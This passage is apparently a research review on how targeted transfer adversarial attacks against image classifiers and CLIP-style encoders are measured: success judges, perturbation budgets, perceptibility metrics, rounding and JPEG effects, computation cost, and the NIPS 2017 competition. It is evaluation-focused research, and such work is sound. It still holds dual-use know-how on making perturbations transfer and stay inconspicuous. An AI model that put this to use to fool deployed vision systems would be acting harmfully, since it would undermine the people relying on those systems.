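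Their independent judge was a ResNet-50 trained on labelled photographs. For each target a, they computed how far its logit stood above the other classes:

mₐ = zₐ − log(mean of exp(z_c) over all other classes c).

They calculated an evidence score by taking the change in mₐ caused by the attack and subtracting the average change for 16 other labels chosen at random. The subtraction removes changes that raise many labels at once. For scale, they blended photographs half and half with real photographs of the target class and, before the main tests, set the score for these blends, 5.37, as a reference level.

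The attacks were run on six encoders: the original CLIP, four adversarially trained versions of CLIP, and SigLIP, which uses a different training objective. The table gives results at ε = 16 from 300 image-target pairs per encoder. The last column shows how often the judge ranked the target among its top five labels.

| Encoder | Alignment | Evidence score | Target in judge's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
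| CLIP | 0.48 | 0.54 | 2.0% |
| FARE (robust) | 0.35 | 2.31 | 8.3% |
| TRADES (robust) | 0.29 | 2.87 | 13.3% |
| PMG (robust) | 0.28 | 3.07 | 13.0% |
| SigLIP | 0.28 | 0.29 | 1.0% |
| TeCoA (robust) | 0.28 | 2.97 | 14.0% |

The original CLIP has the highest alignment, but the judge almost never recognises the target. SigLIP and TeCoA have nearly the same alignment but very different evidence scores. Alignment is therefore useless for comparing success between encoders. Yang and Zhou predicted that higher alignment would go with less evidence across the six encoders, but this also failed, with a rank correlation of 0.03 at ε = 64.

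Within each of the two robust encoders in the main study, FARE and TeCoA, images that gained more alignment also tended to gain more evidence, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.51. For the original CLIP, the correlation was about zero.

The advantage of the robust encoders is well supported. Yang and Zhou compared encoders on the same images and grouped images by class when computing the uncertainty. The robust encoders did better than the original CLIP in all eight planned comparisons. This fits the earlier finding that slightly robust surrogates transfer better, although the encoders were existing checkpoints that may differ in more than robustness.

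It is less clear whether the attacks fully recover the target. No encoder's average reached the reference level of 5.37, even at ε = 64, where TeCoA came closest with 5.24. But when Yang and Zhou repeated the blending on other images, the reference level was 4.65. Three of the results would have passed at that level, and Yang and Zhou call them inconclusive. The choice of images also made a small difference. TeCoA's top-five rate at ε = 64 was 29.3% in one part of the study and 26.7% in another, where more encoders had to classify each original image correctly.

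More optimisation didn't close the gap between alignment and recognition. In a side test on the original CLIP at ε = 64, increasing a standard attack from the 20 steps used in the main tests to 100 raised alignment from 0.49 to 0.63 but lowered the evidence score from 0.75 to 0.61.

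## How large or visible a change may be

A success rate at ε = 16 measures an attack at a single budget. Some attacks gain much more than others from a larger budget, so which of two attacks looks stronger can depend on ε.

### One curve, two measures

For each image, let d be the smallest change with which an attack reaches the target class, where the size of a change is still the largest change to any pixel value. The attack's success-against-ε curve is then

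S(ε) = share of images with d ≤ ε.

A fixed-budget test fixes ε and reports S(ε), the height of the curve at that point. A smallest-change test runs the attack on each image until it succeeds, then reports a typical d. The median d is the budget at which the curve reaches 50%.

Suppose two attacks need these changes on the same ten images:

- Attack A: 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 12, 20, 24, 28, 31
- Attack B: 7, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 20, 22

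| Attack | Success at ε = 8 | Success at ε = 16 | Median change | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 9.5 | 14.0 |
| B | 10% | 80% | 12.5 | 13.3 |

A is better than B at ε = 8 and by the median, but B is better at ε = 16 and by the mean. A needs very little change on half of the images but a lot on the hardest four, and the size of those four changes raises A's mean without affecting its median.

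Measured transfer success can rise steeply between ε = 4 and ε = 16. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025), a competition entry, reports that a conventional attack transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 with 5.2% success at ε = 4, 15.4% at ε = 8 and 43.4% at ε = 16.

Smallest-change tests suit white-box attacks better than transfer attacks, because the search depends on checking whether the attack has succeeded, and a transfer attacker can't see the victim's output. Stopping as soon as the surrogate gives the target label would lose much of the transfer that longer runs bring. Transfer studies therefore usually fix ε, and an experimenter who wants to plot success rate against ε repeats the attack at several budgets. The success rate can even fall as ε grows, because the run at ε = 16 produces a different image from the run at ε = 8 and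 may fail where the smaller change worked.

A generator's success rate is easy to plot against the budget, because the attacker can clip the same raw output to any budget. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues did this for five generators, counting any wrong label as a success. At small budgets, GAPF, which trains its generator to disrupt the surrogate's intermediate features, had a much higher success rate than the other four. At ε = 16, it led CDA by less than 1.5 percentage points on each of three victim models.

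### Scoring the whole curve

For white-box testing, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) propose in *Adversarial Frontiers* reporting results across all budgets instead of at a single one. They run several attacks on every image, each searching for the smallest change that succeeds, and keep the smallest one found. This gives an upper bound on the true minimum, and more computation can only lower that bound.

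To score an attack, they plot the share of images that the classifier still gets right at each ε and take the area under the plot. An image that the classifier gets right at first counts as 1 until ε reaches its d and as 0 from then on, so the full area is simply the mean of d. Scionis and colleagues stop at ε_min, the budget at which the best combination of attacks has fooled the classifier on every image, and rescale the result:

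index = (a₀ · ε_min − area for this attack) / (a₀ · ε_min − area for the best combination),

where a₀ is the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images. An index of 1 means that the attack does as well as the best combination.

In the example above, the best combination takes the smaller of the two numbers for each image, which gives a mean of 10.8 and ε_min = 22. Counting every change larger than 22 as 22 lowers A's mean to 12.3 and leaves B's at 13.3. With a₀ = 1, A scores (22 − 12.3)/(22 − 10.8) = 0.87 and B scores 0.78. The index therefore ranks A first, although B has the smaller mean before this cap. Comparing attacks without choosing a single ε still requires deciding how heavily to penalise an attack's worst images.

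The choice of measure also affected their main comparison, which was with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that tests a classifier at one budget. They compared it with their own set of attacks on 13 classifiers that they had not used to design that set. Their set matched or beat AutoAttack on ten of the 13 over the whole L∞ curve but on only five at AutoAttack's usual budget, where the average gap was just 0.2 points. The ranking of the classifiers also changed with the L∞ budget ε, and all ten ImageNet classifiers moved by at least two places.

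These tests count any wrong label as a success, even when the search targets a particular class. They give a reason to report curves, but they can't show how targeted transfer attacks would rank.

### What the budget leaves open

The budget limits only the largest change, so two images at the same ε can differ in how many values change, by how much, and in what pattern. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures the average amount of change in decibels:

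PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared change).

If every pixel value changes by 16, the PSNR is 24.05 dB, the lowest possible at ε = 16. If only half of the values change by 16 and the rest stay the same, it rises to 27.06 dB.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues measured 23 attacks at ε = 16 on 5,000 images. Besides PSNR, they used four measures:

- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and is 1 for identical images.
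- ΔE measures colour differences on a scale designed to match human vision.
- LPIPS compares the features that a neural network computes from the two images.
- Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the features of all the altered images, taken as a group, with those of the originals.

The table shows some of the results. Higher PSNR and SSIM mean less distortion, as do lower LPIPS and FID. All the attacks listed are untargeted except TTP.

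| Attack | Type | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | Per-image | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.175 | 33.8 |
| Random resizing (DI) | Per-image | 28.0 | 0.713 | 0.176 | 66.1 |
| Momentum (MI) | Per-image | 24.9 | 0.576 | 0.290 | 47.6 |
| Robust surrogate (RFA) | Per-image | 24.5 | 0.751 | 0.226 | 60.3 |
| TTP | Generator | 25.8 | 0.678 | 0.270 | 209.8 |
| GAP | Generator | 25.2 | 0.611 | 0.285 | 146.0 |
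| BIA | Generator | 24.6 | 0.537 | 0.400 | 230.5 |
| CDA | Generator | 24.2 | 0.605 | 0.337 | 1,098.6 |

The measures rank attacks differently. RFA has the highest SSIM of all 23 attacks but the second-lowest PSNR. It changes nearly every pixel value by almost the full amount allowed, but the changes follow the shapes in the photograph, so they lower SSIM less.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues conclude that generators are the most perceptible attacks. The five generators do have the five worst FID scores, but TTP's images are less distorted than the momentum attack's by PSNR, SSIM, ΔE and LPIPS. FID is also a poor guide to what one viewer notices, because it compares sets of images. CDA adds a similar pattern to every photograph, which shifts the whole set in the same direction and produces a very high FID. A person who sees only one image can't notice the repetition, although a defender with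 thousands of images could.

A program can pick up such regularities. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to identify which attack had produced a perturbation. It was right on 98% to 100% of perturbations from each generator but on only 34% of those from DI.

A generator's perturbations can be the least visible among targeted attacks. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), the generator-based CGNC had the best PSNR and SSIM of seven methods at ε = 16, ahead of the per-image logit and SU attacks. The paper attributes this to the smoothing that CGNC applies to its perturbations.

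Targeted per-image attacks differ little in visibility. Li and colleagues measured a dozen variants on four surrogates and found PSNR between 24.56 and 24.93 and SSIM between 0.58 and 0.62. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, their ITDS attack had an LPIPS of 0.36 and CFM had 0.37, so the large gain in success they report for ITDS did not come from a more visible change. If they used the usual ε of 16, these PSNR values correspond to a typical change of about 15, which means the attacks use almost the entire budget nearly everywhere and have little room to differ.

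An attacker can also make a change less visible without lowering ε. *Adversarial Example Soups* (2024) averages several adversarial versions of the same photograph. The average is within ε of the original if every version is. Averaging also partly cancels changes that vary from run to run. For DI, it lowered FID from 95.5 to 70.0 and improved transfer. Such results are still uncommon. According to *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026), researchers have mostly tested inconspicuous attacks in white-box or smallest-change settings and have paid much less attention to whether these attacks stay inconspicuous when they must transfer.

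### What people notice

None of these scores has a threshold that separates visible changes from invisible ones. *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has a mean SSIM of 0.85 at ε = 8, 0.63 at ε = 16 and 0.47 at ε = 32. Its creators decline to call any of these changes imperceptible, because the scores measure distortion, not what people see. Li and colleagues, however, call the changes in their sample images imperceptible at an SSIM of about 0.6.

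Studies with human viewers give different answers. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) includes a survey in which 330 people judged whether pictures of birds had been altered. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions: the original and four altered copies, at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8. They spotted most of the alterations at ε = 4 and over 80% at ε = 8. Answering "altered" every time would have caught every alteration, but the rate would then have been the same at every ε, and it rose with ε.

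*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports far lower detection rates at larger budgets, for attacks on models that handle both images and text. Participants saw 25 altered and 25 unaltered images and flagged 42% of the altered ones at ε = 16 and 27.4% at ε = 8. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared pairs of face images side by side and did no better than chance at ε = 4. Participants in the bird survey saw examples beforehand and saw each photograph more than once, which probably made the changes easier to spot. The studies also used different attacks and images of different subjects. The detection rate therefore depends on the attack, the images and the viewing task, and can't be predicted from ε alone.

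Measured visibility also depends on what people are asked. In a second test from the 2026 study, ten people saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all at ε = 16. The experimenters told them that half were altered and asked them to pick the 20 most suspicious. Participants picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA and about 30% from each of two versions of M-Attack. Because everyone had to pick exactly half the images, the four rates must average 50%, so the 30% isn't an estimate of how often people would notice M-Attack unprompted. The differences between the rates are still good evidence that visibility varies at a fixed ε.

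A small budget doesn't guarantee that an image keeps its meaning. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes altering images from CIFAR-100, a dataset of very small images, within ε = 8. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly saw a house as a road and a sea as a mountain, as the attacker had intended. The test was informal, and the short list may have made those answers more likely. If the result holds up, a classifier that outputs "road" for the altered house has hardly made a mistake.

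### From the computed change to the saved file

The same note reports that an earlier attack had gone well beyond its stated limit. When the attack was kept within that limit, the classifier's accuracy was over 20% instead of almost zero. Loading the saved image, subtracting the original and finding the largest difference would catch this kind of error. Several ordinary processing steps can change that difference.

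A generator's raw output must first be brought within the limit ε, and the method used can affect the average size of the change. Suppose the raw changes to three pixel values are +40, +10 and −5, and ε = 16. Clipping gives +16, +10 and −5, while scaling all three down until the largest fits gives +16, +4 and −2. Both results satisfy the limit, but the average absolute change is 10.3 with clipping and 7.3 with scaling.

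The limit used in training also matters. Researchers commonly train generators at ε = 10, even when the test allows 16. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues retrained GAP at limits from 4 to 32 and tested each version at many limits. Training limits between 8 and 16 worked best overall. Matching the training limit to the test limit didn't help, particularly when the test limit was large, so a generator trained at 10 isn't necessarily at a disadvantage at 16.

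Next, the attacker has to turn fractional values into whole numbers. *DMS* (2024) lists three ways: rounding up, dropping the fraction, and rounding to the nearest whole number. Dropping the fraction treats increases and decreases differently. If the original value is 120, an increase to 120.9 is erased, but a decrease to 119.1 becomes 119, which makes the change slightly larger. Rounding to the nearest whole number keeps changes within a limit of 16 but can push them past a fractional limit. For example, ε = 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 is 7.65 on a scale from 0 to 255, so a change of the maximum size rounds to 8 and exceeds the limit.

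Rounding does the most harm to attacks that seek the smallest change. These attacks stop just across the class boundary, so an error of half a unit per value may undo their success. The DMS method makes this less likely by using the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down.

PNG files keep whole-number pixel values exactly, but JPEG files don't. JPEG represents each small block of the image by coefficients for coarse and fine patterns, then rounds each coefficient to a multiple of some step. *Feature Distillation* (2018), which uses such rounding as a defence, explains how it can both remove a change and enlarge it. If the step is 20 and a perturbation adds 4 to a coefficient of 43, both 43 and 47 round to 40, and the perturbation vanishes. If the coefficient is 49, it rounds to 40 but the altered value, 53, rounds to 60, so the difference grows from 4 to 20. A saved JPEG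 can therefore differ from the original by more than ε in some places while losing much of the attack in others.

Larger changes survive JPEG compression better. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression often restored the correct label after small single-step perturbations but failed to do so after larger ones. Testing an attack without saving the images as JPEGs may therefore inflate its score more at ε = 4 than at ε = 16.

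When images are resized, it matters which version the limit applies to. Wang and colleagues shrink the test images from 299 to 224 pixels across before attacking them, so their ε refers to the smaller version. If a service then rescales the image, each new pixel value is a blend of neighbouring pixels in the old image. A fine pattern that alternates between +16 and −16 may average out to zero, while a smooth one remains. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) uses cropping and rescaling as a defence because they also move the perturbation to different positions. If an experimenter enlarges the attacked image back to 299 pixels and compares it with the original, some of the differences will come only from resizing.

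### Images without a limit, or without an original

Some attacks ignore ε but still start from a photograph, so a distance remains to measure. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) combines it with success in one score:

score = (1/N) · Σᵢ successᵢ · reward(distanceᵢ),

where successᵢ is 1 or 0 and the reward falls as the distance grows. An attack with 90% success and an average reward of 0.5 then ties with one that has 45% success and an average reward of 1. Whoever picks the reward function decides how much visibility one success is worth.

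The 2025 competition entry instead compares attacks at similar SSIM. Its own method, which has no ε limit, reaches 100% success at an SSIM of 0.78, while the conventional attack reaches 15.4% at 0.79. Matching SSIM is fairer than ignoring visibility, but SSIM was also the measure on which RFA looked best, and PSNR gave a very different result.

A class-conditional GAN generates its own digits, so there is no original image against which to measure a change. Tsai argues that such a method shouldn't have to follow a pixel limit, and its 64.20% success rate on the MNIST challenge model was achieved without one. Within the challenge's limit, a single gradient step reached 3.64% and 100 steps reached 7.48%. Adding 50 random restarts raised this to 10.38%, the best result for a per-image attack.

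Tsai's own training experiments show why the success rate needs a second measure. With an ordinary classification loss, the generator drew images of 1 and 7 that grew extra spots and began to look like the target, 2. Tsai then masked the loss, so that an image stopped contributing as soon as the classifier gave it the target label:

L = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[f(x′ᵢ) ≠ t] · ℓ(f(x′ᵢ), t).

This removed the reward for making a successful image look more like a 2. An unmasked generator might well score higher on the classifier just by drawing the target digit.

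The most direct remedy is to require agreement with human labels, as Song and colleagues did. If the classifier outputs the target on a share s of all images and people recognise the intended digit in a share h, both happen in at least s + h − 1 of them. For Tsai's generator, s is 0.642, so the share where both happen would stay above 10.38% if people recognised more than 46.2% of the digits. That would show a real weakness in the classifier, but not an advantage over per-image optimisation.

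Label agreement also ignores image quality. A smeared 3 with stray marks counts as much as a clean one if people can still read it. Realism ratings capture these differences. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 ratings of real photographs and images from unrestricted attacks, with a margin of ±0.2 for treating the two as indistinguishable. People could easily tell them apart, despite earlier claims that such attacks were imperceptible. Attacks with high success rates were not the hardest to notice.

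Realism ratings have the opposite weakness, because a flawless picture of the target class would get a perfect rating without fooling anyone. A low rating may also come from the image generator's own limits rather than from the attack. Tsai concedes that some of the generated colour images look unconvincing and blames the underlying GAN. Tsai made these images by retraining an existing GAN for a few epochs, so the GAN's output before retraining, given the same class and random noise, can serve as the missing original. The difference between the two outputs would then have an ε, but it would measure only what the retraining changed, not whether either picture looks real.

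## Cost: training, data and time per image

A per-image attack requires almost all of its computation after the attacker has an image and a target, while a generator-based attack requires most of it beforehand, to train the generator. Which one requires less computation in total depends on how many images the attacker wants to alter and how many target classes those images need.

### Seconds per image

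A per-image attack with M steps takes

t_image = M · (t_forward + t_backward),

where the two times are for one pass forward through the surrogate and one pass back to get the gradient. A generator needs one forward pass through its own network. Yang and colleagues give these approximate times per image:

| Attack | Steps | Inception-v3 surrogate | ResNet-152 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 10 | 130 ms | 185 ms |
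| Momentum and random resizing | 20 | 260 ms | 370 ms |
| Logit | 300 | 3,900 ms | 5,550 ms |
| C-GSP generator | none | 15 ms | 10 ms |

Each step takes about 13 ms on Inception-v3 and 18.5 ms on ResNet-152, so the attacker can save time by stopping early, though the attack will succeed less often. At 100 steps, the logit attack would take a third of the time and, judging by the 2020 tests, keep most of its success.

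Some newer attacks need much more computation at each step. Li and colleagues timed several on an RTX 3090 graphics card, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and eight images at a time. Admix, the only one not yet described, mixes other images into the input.

| Attack | Seconds per image | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing (DI) | 0.39 | 2.8 GB |
| CFM | 0.42 | 3.2 GB |
| Admix | 3.3 | 14.6 GB |
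| BSR | 4.5 | 18.8 GB |
| ITDS | 5.7 | 2.9 GB |
| SIA | 7.2 | 19.0 GB |

CFM takes only 8% longer than plain random resizing. ITDS transfers better than CFM but takes nearly 14 times as long. BSR and SIA use a lot of memory because they process several transformed copies of the image at once. Wei and colleagues report 2.3 seconds per image for their SU attack and 2.6 for ODI, with a limit of 300 steps.

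### Speed claims and their baselines

Yang and colleagues claim that their generator is more than ten times as efficient as gradient-based attacks. In their own timings on Inception-v3, it is 260 times as fast as the 300-step logit attack and 8.7 times as fast as the 10-step momentum attack, which is just short of the claim. The 260-fold figure is more useful for targeted transfer, because the 10-step attack reached the target class on only about 0.5% of images, averaged over six ordinary victim models.

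Extra steps don't make every per-image attack effective. In *CAAD 2018* (2018), a competition entry, the momentum attack ran for 1,000 steps and succeeded on at most 0.84% of images against four models outside its set of surrogates. Adding random preprocessing made targeted transfer significant, but only with about 100 steps or more. A time limit that allows 10 or 20 steps therefore excludes the settings in which per-image attacks work.

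Phan, Xie and colleagues (2020) made the largest speed claim. In *CAG*, they trained one conditional generator for all target classes and claimed it was at least 500 times as fast as leading iterative attacks. On a Tesla V100, it altered 10,000 small CIFAR-10 images in 1.44 seconds. PGD, which is nearly the same as the iterative sign method, took 12 minutes and 56 seconds with at most 50 steps, about 539 times as long.

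The number of steps explains only part of this ratio. If PGD took all 50 steps on every image, each step lasted about 11 times as long as a full pass through the generator. If it stopped early, each step lasted even longer. In the timings by Yang and colleagues, however, one step and one generator pass took about the same time. Differences in the networks, batch size or attack software may account for some of the discrepancy. Although the 500-fold figure is fair for that test, it is a poor estimate of the speed-up on other systems.

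Phan and colleagues also timed the Carlini–Wagner attack, which took over 10 hours for 1,000 images, or more than 36 seconds each. It ran 10 rounds of 10,000 steps to find the smallest change that would succeed. Its perturbations were less than a tenth the length of CAG's, so the two attacks were solving different problems.

Unlike most generators, CAG also needs a classifier at attack time. The attacker uses it to compute part of CAG's input, a heat map of the regions that support the image's true label (called a class activation map).

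*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) describes its generator's time per image as comparable to that of iterative attacks, or possibly shorter, and does not claim a large advantage.

### What training takes

*S⁴ST* (2024) measured 10 hours of training on an RTX 4090, using 50,000 ImageNet images, for the single-target generator M3D to reach about 60% success for one target. The paper promotes a rival per-image method, though it reports using M3D's default settings.

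*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* reports training times of the same order. One pass through the whole ImageNet training set took about 4 hours on the same type of card for the basic generators and about 25 hours for the most demanding version. Training used over 90% of the card's memory.

Conditional generators also differ in training time. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares three of them on one RTX 3090, with 65,000 pairs of source and target images per epoch. Its own method took about a third as long to train as GAKer, the generator from *Any Target Can be Offense* (2024), and about a quarter as long as CGNC.

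A generator does not always need the full published training time. Naseer and colleagues trained TTP for 20 epochs, but after one epoch it already transferred better than GAP and CDA did after 20.

### When a generator pays off

Suppose the attacker needs K separate generators, each with training time T_train, and wants to alter N images. The generators take K · T_train + N · t_generator in total, and the per-image attack takes N · t_image. The two are equal at

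N = K · T_train / (t_image − t_generator).

With M3D's 10 hours, SU's 2.3 seconds and 15 ms for a generator pass, one target gives

N = 36,000 / (2.3 − 0.015) ≈ 15,800 images.

These three timings come from different studies and probably different machines, so the answer is only a rough guide. The next table shows the same calculation for other per-image attacks and for an assumed training time of 24 hours.

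| Per-image attack | Seconds per image | Break-even, 10 hours (measured for M3D) | Break-even, 24 hours (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFM | 0.42 | 89,000 | 213,000 |
| SU | 2.3 | 15,800 | 38,000 |
| Logit, Inception-v3 | 3.9 | 9,300 | 22,000 |
| ITDS | 5.7 | 6,300 | 15,000 |

*S⁴ST* reports that a simple per-image attack that needs no training data matched M3D's success in 40 minutes. M3D's ten hours of training is 15 times as long, so M3D would start to save time at about 15 times the number of images attacked in those 40 minutes. If that number was the usual 1,000, the per-image attack took 2.4 seconds per image, and M3D would save time only beyond about 15,000 images.

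Counting gradients makes it possible to compare the computation of methods run on different machines. TTP trains for 20 epochs on 50,000 images and an altered copy of each, so it computes surrogate gradients for 2 million adversarial images. A 300-step attack that processes one image per step reaches that number after attacking about 6,700 images. The Everywhere attack, which takes 200 steps per attacked image and processes ten images at each step, reaches it after 1,000. The true break-even points are somewhat higher, because this count leaves out running and updating the generator.

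The formula counts every altered image equally, whether or not it fools the classifier. An attacker who wants a certain number of successes should multiply t_image by s_generator / s_image, the ratio of the two success rates. If the generator succeeds twice as often as the per-image attack, the break-even point for SU and 10 hours of training falls from 15,800 images to about 7,900.

Papers tend to use test sets whose size suits the method they are testing. Naseer and colleagues attacked 49,950 images for each of ten targets, or 499,500 in all. At 2.3 seconds per image, a per-image attack would take 13 days. Ten generators with M3D's training time would take about 100 hours to train and 2 hours to run. On the 1,000 images of the ImageNet-compatible set, a per-image attack takes 38 minutes, while training even one generator would take about 10 hours.

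### Target coverage dominates the bill

Covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes with single-target generators would take 10,000 hours at 10 hours each, or about 14 months on one graphics card.

Each surrogate also needs its own generators. Zeng and colleagues wanted to compare TTP with per-image attacks from four surrogates, but calculated that random or least-likely targets would require 4 × 1,000 generators, so they limited the comparison to ten targets and one surrogate. Training all 4,000 generators at M3D's speed would take one GPU over four and a half years. A per-image attack at 2.3 seconds could cover the same 4,000 combinations of image and surrogate in about two and a half hours.

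An experimenter who knows the targets in advance would need fewer than 4,000 generators. If 1,000 labels are drawn independently from 1,000 classes, about 632 different classes are expected to appear. Training generators for only those classes would save about a third of the training but still require over 2,500 generators.

With conditional generators, one network per surrogate can in principle be enough, which means four networks in this example. In practice, a shared network succeeds less often across the targets. Zeng and colleagues trained one C-GSP generator for ten classes, and its success rate averaged 47.3% over four victim models. TTP, which uses a separate generator for each class, averaged 59.8%. The two methods also use different losses, so sharing one network may not explain the whole gap.

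As a compromise, C-GSP covers all 1,000 classes with 20 generators per surrogate. Assuming each takes 24 hours to train, they would save time over SU after about 756,000 images in total. With 1,000 single-target generators, it would take 38 million images. Yang and colleagues suggest using their generators for datasets with millions of images, which fits this estimate.

Storage also grows with K, but it is a much smaller obstacle. Phan and colleagues report that a GAP generator takes about 30 MB, so 1,000 of them take 30 GB. CAG takes 222 MB for all 1,000 classes, with 192 MB for a learned pattern for each class and 30 MB for the network. Separate GAP generators would take less space for seven targets or fewer. Training time and storage limited Phan and colleagues to five GAP generators for each of two architectures.

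### Data that success rates hide

Beyond the surrogate and the image under attack, the methods need the following networks and data:

| Attack | Networks to train for 1,000 targets, one surrogate | Images for training | Photographs of each target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, SU | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CFM | 0 | 0, but uses other images in the batch | 0 |
| TTP | 1,000 | 50,000 | 1,300 |
| M3D | 1,000 | 50,000, with labels | 0 |
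| C-GSP | 20 | ImageNet or MS-COCO, another photograph collection | 0 |

TTP would need 1.3 million target photographs to cover every class, roughly the whole ImageNet training set. Wei and colleagues object that such methods are hard to use in practice because they assume access to the training data.

The objection is strongest for the target photographs. The other images are easier to replace. Naseer and colleagues trained TTP on paintings instead of ImageNet photographs, but still took the photographs of the target class from ImageNet. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the success rate fell from 78.2% to 73.1% on VGG-19 but rose from 81.6% to 84.8% on DenseNet-121.

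Per-image attacks also depend on data indirectly, because they use a surrogate trained on over a million labelled images. An attacker who downloads public weights doesn't need those images. But if no public model covers the victim's classes, the attacker must first collect data and train a surrogate for either kind of attack. The same images could then train a generator, so the per-image attack would lose much of its advantage in data.

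Zeng and colleagues divide targeted attacks into "resource-intensive" methods, which train extra classifiers or generators, and "simple-gradient" methods, which only optimise the image. CFM fits neither group exactly, because it uses other images but doesn't train an extra classifier or generator. Someone attacking a batch of photographs already has these other images, but someone with a single photograph would have to find a few more. They need no labels and don't have to show the target class. Admix also mixes in other images, so a rule that excluded CFM from the per-image attacks would also exclude Admix. It makes more sense to count both as per-image attacks and state how many extra images they used.

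## Competitions that test every attack against every defence

A public competition gives every entrant the same images, victims, budgets and time limit, which removes many of the differences that make published success rates hard to compare. Google Brain ran such a competition for the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2017, and the organisers and several leading teams described it in a joint report (Kurakin et al.).

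### The 2017 rules

The competition had separate tracks for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. A defence was a classifier meant to label altered images correctly. Entrants submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack on every image, then every defence on every altered image. Attackers couldn't inspect or query the other teams' defences, but they could test their programs in three optional development rounds.

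The organisers wanted images that nobody had used to tune a method, so they collected new photographs, labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They released 1,000 of the images for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final round. The development images later became the usual test set.

These photographs are unusually easy to classify. Inception-v3 mislabelled only 3.1% of the public images in tests reported in *CAAD 2018*, compared with 23.3% of ordinary ImageNet photographs in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017). Errors on unaltered images therefore contributed little to the untargeted scores, at least against ordinary classifiers.

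In the final round, the organisers worked in four steps:

1. They split the 5,000 images into 50 batches of 100 and drew ε at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 for each batch.
2. They ran each attack on each batch, giving it ε and, in the targeted track, a target class for every image.
3. They projected each output to within ε of the original image, whatever the attack had done.
4. They ran each defence on the projected images.

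A program had 500 seconds for each batch, or five seconds per image, on a machine with one Tesla K80 graphics card. If it took longer, the organisers stopped it and gave it the next batch.

All attacks received the same ε for a given batch, so the random draw didn't give any attack a larger budget. But a score from this competition covers four budgets averaging about 10, so it can't be compared directly with a success rate at ε = 16.

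### The score and the crash rule

A targeted attack a received the score

score(a) = (1 / (|D| · N)) · Σ_d Σₖ 1[d(a(xₖ, tₖ)) = tₖ],

where D is the set of defences, N is the number of images, and tₖ is the target class for image xₖ. This is the ordinary targeted success rate, averaged over the defences with equal weight. For untargeted attacks, the condition in brackets was that the defence's label differed from the true one.

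If an attack crashed or ran out of time, it scored zero on the images it failed to produce but kept its points from the others. A defence that failed on any image dropped out of D for all attacks. The organisers chose this rule so that attackers would neither gain nor lose points by making a defence crash. Similarly, an attack that failed on any image didn't count towards the defences' scores.

The published totals reveal how many entries this removed. The winning targeted attack had 211,161 successes and a score of 0.402211, which gives

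211,161 / (0.402211 × 5,000) = 105 defences.

Entrants had submitted 107, so two had dropped out. The same calculation for the winning defence gives 145 scored attacks out of 156.

### The targeted results

The targeted track had 65 entries. The table shows the top five and the organisers' best baseline, the plain iterative sign method with 20 steps.

| Rank | Team | Score | Median seconds per batch |
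|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 0.402 | 392 |
| 2 | Sangxia | 0.369 | 414 |
| 3 | FatFingers | 0.368 | 493 |
| 4 | Anil Thomas | 0.365 | 495 |
| 5 | WNP | 0.348 | 487 |
| 24 | Best baseline | 0.200 | 127 |

The winning targeted attack doubled the baseline's score but scored only about half as high as the best untargeted attack, which scored 0.782. Even the best untargeted baseline, a single gradient step, scored 0.346.

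The next three teams could easily have finished in a different order. Sangxia had 391 more successes than FatFingers out of 525,000 attempts, equivalent to fooling all 105 defences on about four more images. If Sangxia had missed the time limit on one typical batch, it would have lost 2% of its points and finished fourth. The third- and fourth-placed attacks typically finished only five to seven seconds before the limit, so their teams were taking a real risk to run a few extra steps.

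### A winning score with almost no transfer

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, used the momentum attack on several networks at once. For ε below 8, it attacked two networks for 40 steps: ordinary Inception-v3, with a weight of one third, and an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, with two thirds. For larger budgets, it added three adversarially trained versions of Inception-v3 and ran 20 steps. Each image required 80 or 100 gradient computations. The team also rounded each momentum entry to a whole number from −2 to 2 instead of taking only its sign, so pixel values with weak gradients could stay unchanged while those with strong gradients moved further.

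The team reported that its targeted examples did not transfer at all, so it concentrated on white-box success against commonly used networks. According to *CAAD 2018*, it chose these networks mainly because defenders were likely to use them. Its score of 0.402 is equivalent to complete success against 42 of the 105 defences and none against the rest. The score therefore depends heavily on how well the team guessed which public networks other entrants would submit, and is poor evidence of how the attack performs against an unknown network.

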